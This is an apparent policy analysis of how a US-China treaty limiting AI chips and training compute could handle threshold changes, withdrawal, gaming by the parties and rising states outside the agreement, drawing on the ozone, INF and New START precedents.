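The ozone treaties show how states can change a limit without signing a new treaty each time. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mainly committed its members to research, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added binding cuts. The protocol's members can tighten the cuts on any chemical it already covers through a procedure called adjustment:

1. Scientific and technical panels assess the evidence at least every four years.
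2. A member proposes a change at least six months before a meeting.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after the official notification, the change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The adjustment procedure has worked well. In 1987, the members planned to halve developed countries' use of CFCs by the end of the century, but by 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all of it by 1996.

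An AI agreement could copy the division between adjustments and amendments, but the two-thirds voting rule would be harder to copy. In a council of two, a two-thirds majority requires both members. In a larger one, neither the United States nor China is likely to let smaller countries outvote it on its own security.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let either the United States or China veto any change to its thresholds. A technical body would test models trained within the rules to learn what a given amount of training could achieve, and could then propose new thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Amending the main articles would also require the council's consensus. Other members could only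 make recommendations.

This arrangement would be fast, but a country that benefited from an outdated threshold could restore it by withholding approval for 30 days. It would be safer to keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries voted to lift it. Governments might accept this if the director could cut a threshold by no more than half at a time.

### How a party may leave

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out general rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a party can leave in the way the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no exit clause, a party has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies one.

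Article 62 covers a "fundamental change of circumstances", but it is very narrow. A party can use it only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this ground to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The court found that these changes didn't transform Hungary's obligations radically enough, and said that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

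Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That would be hard to argue if the members had discussed the possibility while drafting the agreement, since they would then have foreseen it. A treaty that included projections of each party's computing capacity would have the same problem, so it would need its own exit clause.

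Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau that found exit clauses in 60% of 142 treaties, though in fewer than half of the security agreements. The usual notice period was 12 or 6 months. Most clauses don't require a state to give a reason for leaving. Arms-control treaties often do, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough. Withdrawal is fairly rare. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004, and states had withdrawn from 191 of them.

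Koremenos and Nau distinguish notice periods from waiting periods, during which no state can give notice. Notice periods tend to be longer when states would be tempted to cheat, and waiting periods tend to be longer when states face a commitment problem. The Paris climate agreement has both. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the three-year waiting period and one-year notice period kept the country in the agreement until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. The next president rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. A waiting period could similarly let an AI agreement outlast one hostile government, but it would be much less useful against a permanent shift in power.

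Some treaties also have an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations. Governments used the one in GATT, the postwar trade agreement, 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to protect industries from imports. They were supposed to compensate the countries they hurt, but did so less and less often. An escape clause would be riskier in an AI agreement, because a government can remove a tariff after a year but can't easily undo the training of a dangerous model.

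The two detailed proposals for AI exits differ sharply:

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Unlimited |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardise the country's supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| What the leaver must give up | Nothing specified | Its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |

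Finke chose four months by imagining that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but one developer had finished a frontier data centre in about four. Members would want to be free to respond before the outsider was ready. The estimate assumes that construction times won't get shorter, but Finke notes that they might, particularly for smaller data centres.

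The 12-month withdrawal period proposed by Scher and colleagues protects the countries that stay. During that year, the departing state would have to show that it couldn't develop dangerous AI after leaving, and hand over or permanently disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit. If it later worked on superintelligence, the others could sabotage or attack its facilities.

This would make a government lose a lot by leaving, so by Powell's test the agreement could survive a larger shift in power. But a government that was leaving in order to race would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first. In practice, the rule would mainly give the other members a justification for acting against that government. Helfer also warns that if exit is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may break the treaty instead of leaving. Secret cheating is worse for an AI agreement than open withdrawal, because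 the other members would need months to discover it.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Without these, a treaty could reasonably use both notice periods: four months if inspectors confirm that an outside state is building a large data centre, and 12 months otherwise.

### A sample clause

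The following clause uses the two equal parties from the table. The technical body is an independent inspectorate.

1. Neither party shall hold more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The total includes rented chips and the upper end of the technical body's estimate of undeclared chips.
2. Every three months, the technical body shall estimate each party's response window.
3. If either window is shorter than six months, the parties shall begin a review within 30 days. The review shall deal only with the limits needed to restore the window.
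4. If the parties have not agreed on new limits within 180 days, the technical body shall set the same limit for both, at a level that gives each a window of seven months. Each party shall place its excess chips in sealed storage under joint guard within 90 days. This limit shall remain in force until both parties agree to replace it.
5. Either party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. Limits, inspections and any pending review shall continue during that time.

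With the figures in the table, the review would start about a year after signing. If the talks failed, the new limit would take effect around month 18, when a breakout would need 10.6 million chip-months. The new limit would be 10.6 ÷ (7 + 3 − 4), or about 1.77 million chips, so a party at the old limit would have to seal about 730,000 chips. Until it finished sealing them, its response window would be at least about five months, still a month longer than detection takes.

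The default restores seven months because restoring only six would trigger another review at the next quarterly estimate. The default doesn't depend on how many chips a party has when talks fail, so neither party gains by buying more beforehand. The clause also restricts what the rising party can demand, since it can't get a higher limit by refusing to agree.

The six-month floor gives the parties time to negotiate before the window falls below the four-month detection time. That floor may still be too low, because in Gan's main example the inspections needed to deter cheating became too expensive once the window fell below 6.89 months.

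Parties of very different sizes would need other terms. In the earlier projection, the stronger party had 18 million chips and a response window of only 1.9 months. To reach the six-month floor, it would have to give up 82% of its chips, and it would almost certainly refuse. A remote switch that let the weaker party disable those chips almost immediately would cut the response time to close to zero and extend the window to 4.9 months. That is still shorter than the floor, but longer than detection takes.

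### How the parties could game it

The next table shows how four tactics would change the calculated window at the end of the first year if each party held 2.5 million declared chips. An honest calculation would give 5.9 months.

| Tactic | Reported window | True window | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide 500,000 chips | 5.9 months | 5.1 months | Sales records, unexplained power use, whistleblowers |
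| Hide an algorithm that halves the computing needed | 5.9 months | 3.4 months | Unusually capable models from small training runs, sudden price cuts for AI services |
| Finish all the preparation in advance | 5.9 months | 1.9 months | Interviews with researchers, auditors in laboratories |
| Exaggerate your own response time by two months, to force a lower limit on your rival | 3.9 months | 5.9 months | Joint drills |

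Counting the upper estimate of a party's undeclared chips toward its limit makes hiding chips less useful, because even suspected chips reduce the number it can openly keep. This also penalises an honest party with poor records, but that party can lower the estimate by letting inspectors see more.

Preparing in advance is the most dangerous of these tactics, and it may not break the rules. A party could assemble a team, collect data and write code under cover of permitted work. To detect this, Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, monitor where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A cautious drafter could instead assume that preparation takes no time, which would lower the limit that gives a six-month window at signing from 3.2 million chips to about 1.8 million.

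A party could also dispute the estimate of the computing needed for a breakout. If it persuaded the technical body at the end of the first year that a breakout still took 16 million chip-months, the calculated window would be 7.4 months and no review would start. The technical body could guard against this by asking each party for sealed forecasts of how capable the next permitted models will be. If a party's forecasts always erred in the direction that suited it, the body could give that party's estimates less weight. The body's own figure should apply during any appeal, so that nobody can delay a review by objecting.

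A party could also exploit the default limit. A party whose chips are half idle loses little by sealing 29% of them, while a rival that uses all of its chips would have to cut back its AI services. The first party might publish an efficient algorithm to trigger a review, then refuse every offer for 180 days. Inspectors' records of chip use would show which side had less to lose by waiting. The parties could reduce this advantage by letting the busier one keep running some of the chips it would otherwise have to seal, under joint control and on work that both sides had approved.

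Finally, a party could give notice without wanting to leave. Helfer notes that the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to put pressure on their members, then rejoined after those members changed their behaviour. Under the sample clause, giving notice wouldn't stop a review or suspend the default, so a party couldn't use it to avoid an imminent cut. It could still threaten to race after the 12 months, and its rival would have to judge whether the threat was serious. Chip orders, new power contracts and the recruitment of researchers would be better evidence of its intentions than anything it said in the talks.

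## Allowing for states that did not sign

The sample clause compares the two parties only with each other. A cap that two countries adopt to restrain each other can leave both exposed to a third country that has not accepted one.

### An outsider that doubles every year

Suppose the two parties keep a fixed cap of 2.5 million H100-equivalents each. A third state starts with a tenth of that and doubles its stock every year. A breakout again takes four months of preparation and 16 million chip-months of computing. In the last column, better algorithms reduce the computing needed by 24% a year, as in the example behind the sample clause.

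| End of year | Third state's chips | Share of the cap | Breakout time | Breakout time with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 250,000 | 10% | 68 months | 68 months |
| 1 | 500,000 | 20% | 36 months | 28 months |
| 2 | 1 million | 40% | 20 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 2 million | 80% | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 4 million | 160% | 8 months | 5.3 months |

The third state passes the cap in the fourth year, but it can become dangerous sooner. It has no treaty inspectors, so suppose the parties would need eight months to detect a breakout there instead of four, plus the usual three to respond. With better algorithms, its breakout time falls below those 11 months after about 2.3 years, when it has only half the chips the cap allows. Drafters should therefore track the state's breakout time rather than wait for its stock to reach the cap.

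Doubling every year is slower than the recent growth in world AI computing capacity, which has been 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At 3.3-fold a year, the outsider would pass the cap in less than two years.

### The missile treaty China never signed

The United States and Russia had this problem with missiles. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States destroyed 846 of them. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

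China wasn't a party to the INF Treaty, and it deployed thousands of land-based missiles that could threaten American forces and allies in Asia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). In 2007, the United States and Russia jointly called on other countries to give up such missiles too, but China kept building them.

In 2014, the United States concluded that Russia had broken the treaty by developing a cruise missile now known as the 9M729. Russia denied it. On 20 October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing the Russian violation and the fact that the treaty didn't bind China. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August.

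It is hard to tell how much China mattered. According to PBS, Trump complained in a written statement that the United States could not be the only country "unilaterally bound" by the treaty. But a senior official denied that any country except Russia had influenced the decision, Good Morning America reported. The official had a reason to say so, because a Russian violation justified leaving much better than a Chinese build-up that broke no promise.

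The military case for leaving because of China was also debatable. The treaty didn't limit missiles on ships and aircraft, and the United States had few places in Asia to put land-based ones. Supporters of withdrawal replied that mobile launchers on land would be cheaper and less vulnerable. But the United States had no missile of the banned type ready, and a new ballistic one would take at least five years to deploy.

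Russia's violation probably ended the treaty, but China's missiles also weakened the case for saving it. Even if Russia had returned to compliance, the treaty would still have kept the United States from matching China's land-based force. Because the treaty's limit was zero, the parties couldn't respond with a modest joint increase, as the naval escalator clauses had allowed. They could only accept China's advantage, persuade China to join, or abandon the treaty.

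### Trying to bring China in later

When the United States left the INF Treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called on Russia and China to join it in arms control "beyond the bilateral treaties of the past", in a statement quoted by NTD. During 2020, the Trump administration pressed China to join talks on a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China refused. President Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

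*Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that days before New START expired in February 2026, Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement," and wanted China to be part of it. The expiry left no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing". Xi's statement before the meeting didn't repeat the demand for deep cuts, so China may be slightly more willing to negotiate.

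Part of the difficulty is choosing a warhead limit for China. China had roughly 240 warheads when New START was signed and about 600 by 2025, so giving it the same limit of 1,550 as the United States and Russia would permit a large build-up. A lower limit would require China to accept permanent inferiority, as the naval treaties had required of Japan.

China wasn't the only obstacle, since the war in Ukraine had already wrecked inspections and most other cooperation between the two signatories. But the years spent asking for a three-way treaty produced neither Chinese limits nor a replacement for the existing ones. An AI agreement would have much less time to deal with states that did not sign, because the chip stock in the example grows 2.5-fold in 16 months, whereas China's arsenal took about 15 years to grow that much.

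### Which states could matter for AI

A country could threaten an AI agreement by hosting large data centres, supplying the chips and machines that others need, or making important discoveries. Few countries could do all three alone.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so those other countries would have roughly 3 million. This is a rough estimate because the shares and the total don't cover exactly the same period. Together, these countries already have more than the cap for one party in the example.

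The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has some of the largest plans. In May 2025, it and the United States unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build with American partners (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The deal would also let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). So far, the builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which are now being tested (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

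Suppose that a Blackwell chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and does the work of 2.5 H100s. The first 200 megawatts could then run 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the number the third state in the example starts with. The full campus could run 6.25 million, two and a half times the cap.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain is planning more than 6 gigawatts of data centers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large developments announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but projects that only about 11% of the world's AI computing will be outside the United States, China and Europe by the end of the decade.

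Announced data centers are a poor guide to how much computing capacity exists. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI counts in the whole world, so the ranking must include sites that have not been built yet. A treaty body that relied on it would raise the alarm years too early.

Countries that supply the chip industry can affect an agreement even if they own few chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Any of these countries could help a non-signatory build chips or stop it from doing so. They have more influence than usual now because chip production has become the main limit on new data centres, according to CNAS (2026),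 a Washington think tank.

Strong AI developers outside the United States and China are less of a worry for now, because those two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models in the database behind *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. But researchers elsewhere could discover a much more efficient training method, and would be free to publish it if their country hadn't accepted a research ban.

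### Chips a state hosts and chips it controls

A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johor may belong to an American company and serve customers in China. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they keep some of it abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish the companies based in a country from the production on its territory, and warn that neither is enough to show that its government is in control.

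The distinction between hosting chips and owning them can greatly change a breakout estimate. Suppose a state hosts 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but its own companies own only 300,000 of them. It would need 57 months to break out using only those, but less than 15 if it seized the rest and could make them work. The owners could make seizure less useful by withholding software, repairs and remote access, or by fitting switches that disable the chips. An agreement could require such switches on any large foreign-owned cluster, though host governments would dislike a foreign company being able to turn off the AI their hospitals use.

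Treaty records should therefore list each site's host, owner and main users. American export rules already depend on a data centre's customers as well as its location, and the November 2026 rule adds together sites that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains.

Host governments may not have this information themselves. In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia, because local officials lacked the records to enforce American rules (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce* (2026)).

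War could also make hosted chips harder to monitor. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target, the UAE began replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. The new design is a sensible defence against missiles, but it would lengthen both detection and response times if an agreement's members relied on satellite images to find a breakout and on the threat of an attack to stop it.

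### Could a coalition manage without everyone else?

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that an agreement could work even if some countries did not join. Its reason is that few companies can make advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, the team says, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

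The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. It would move its own chips into monitored sites so outsiders couldn't secretly rent them. It would ban its citizens from helping with prohibited research anywhere in the world. Meanwhile, the outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions, then move to cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

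The team acknowledges that outsiders would cause problems even if they never got close to superintelligence. Monitoring them would be expensive, especially for small countries that joined early. Researchers might move abroad, and companies free of safety rules could undercut those in member states. Algorithms developed outside the coalition would also reduce the number of chips a breakout needs. The team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way.

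The table uses the three-state example to estimate how long it would take for the outsider's breakout time to fall from 68 months to 11, when the others could no longer stop it in time. The columns are for research bans that slow algorithmic progress to a quarter or half of its normal pace.

| What happens to the outsider's 250,000 chips | Algorithms at a quarter of normal pace | Algorithms at half of normal pace |
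|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every year | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| It gets 250,000 more each year | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| No new chips, 1% fail each year | 8.4 years | 4.1 years |
| No new chips, 10% fail each year | 13 years | 5.0 years |

Cutting off the chip supply completely delays the danger far longer than rationing it. Limiting the outsider to 250,000 new H100-equivalents a year instead of letting it double adds only a few months. A complete cutoff gives the coalition four to 13 years, so the paper's argument is reasonable if the coalition can enforce the cutoff and slow down research. Failing chips help less than the paper suggests, since an outsider with access to spare parts might lose only 1% of its chips a year.

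These figures also assume that the coalition includes China. If it doesn't, China is an outsider with about 10% of the world's AI computing power and its own chip factories. The coalition also needs TSMC, which is in Taiwan, but Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. The parties might need to arrange for TSMC to accept inspectors without Taiwan's government joining the treaty.

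The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and sabotage and bombing set back Iran's programme without persuading Iran to give up enrichment. The world can survive one more nuclear-armed state, but the team believes that a single unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so matching the nuclear record wouldn't be good enough. Threatening to disable hardware would also be much more dangerous if the outsider were a nuclear-armed country such as India or Russia.

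Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions may alienate American allies and encourage them to build their own supply chains. A joint US-Chinese cartel might provoke even more resentment, since other countries could no longer turn to one power when the other refused to sell.

### Other remedies and what they cost

The founders would need to make fewer concessions to a state that joined early. In the example, a state with 250,000 chips might accept a limit of 500,000 in return for technical help. By the end of the third year it would have 2 million chips and would probably demand the same limit as the founders. The founders could offer it a low limit with scheduled increases, but each increase would shorten its breakout time. If the treaty required unanimity, each additional member would also make later changes harder.

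**Supervised computing access** could give countries outside the agreement a reason to join. The MIRI team would combine it with technical help for poorer countries. Egan also wants the United States to provide partners with computing power below the frontier, but to draw them closer to America and limit China's influence. Under an agreement, Beijing could therefore see an offer from Washington alone as an attempt to recruit allies. A joint offer from the two governments would be more reassuring, although host countries might then worry that either power could cut them off.

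**A joint increase** would raise both parties' caps when an outsider came close to them. Neither party would then feel that it had to leave to keep up, but each would become more dangerous to the other. At the original cap of 2.5 million, ignoring better algorithms, each party has a breakout time of 10.4 months, which leaves the other a margin of 3.4 months. If both caps rose to 4 million to match the outsider, the margin would fall to one month. It would disappear at about 5.3 million, which the outsider would reach roughly a year after passing the original cap.

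Giving the parties more chips also doesn't lengthen the outsider's breakout time. It helps them win a race, but winning would do little good if the first dangerous system could cause a catastrophe. Adding chips makes more sense if they are used for defence, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and both parties can verify that use.

**A right to leave** is for cases where the other remedies fail. Finke chose the four-month notice period with a fast-rising outsider in mind. But if one main party leaves, the other is freed from its limits too. Besides the outsider with 2.5 million chips, the departing country might soon face a second unrestricted rival with far greater resources. A better first step would be to let both parties suspend a particular limit for a fixed period while inspections continue.

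Chadefaux's result about third parties also applies here. A state may prefer fighting one rival to disarming in front of another, so each remedy above has to protect the two signatories against the outsider without making them too afraid of each other.

### When an outsider unites the signatories, and when it divides them

A rising state outside the agreement is most likely to bring the signatories together if it is independent of both. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but they worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted many more countries to have the bomb. The United States and Russia made a joint appeal on missiles in 2007 for a similar reason. If a third state developed its own chips and threatened to build superintelligence first, Washington and Beijing could have the same reason to cooperate.

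The signatories are more likely to suspect each other if a state outside the agreement depends on one of them. Chinese officials could see an American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi as extra American capacity outside the cap. American officials already worry about Chinese companies using data centres in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, which is partly why they tightened the rules in November, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026).

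Trade figures give them some reason for concern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove that the Chinese government organised any smuggling, but American officials would have to consider that possibility under an agreement.

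Suppose the outsider in the example has 2 million chips after three years, and one signatory might be able to use them. Leaving aside better algorithms, that signatory's breakout time would be 7.6 months instead of 10.4, and its rival's margin would fall from 3.4 months to about two weeks. The rival couldn't safely ignore that possibility, even without proof. The MIRI team also warns that members could secretly move research to countries outside the agreement, and that fear of this could undermine trust even if nobody did it.

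An agreement could reduce the suspicion by counting foreign chips towards the limit of whichever party's companies own or use them. If an American company owned a cluster and a Chinese one rented it, the chips could count towards both limits until the renter's access ended. Inspectors from both parties would visit the site together, if the host allowed it.

The parties could go further and require both governments to approve large chip deliveries to third countries. Neither government could then secretly use declared chips to build up a friendly country outside the agreement. But Beijing would gain a veto over American sales to allies such as Japan or the UAE, which Congress would be very unlikely to accept. Advance notice of each delivery, with a right to inspect where the chips went, would provide much of the same reassurance, and Congress might accept it.
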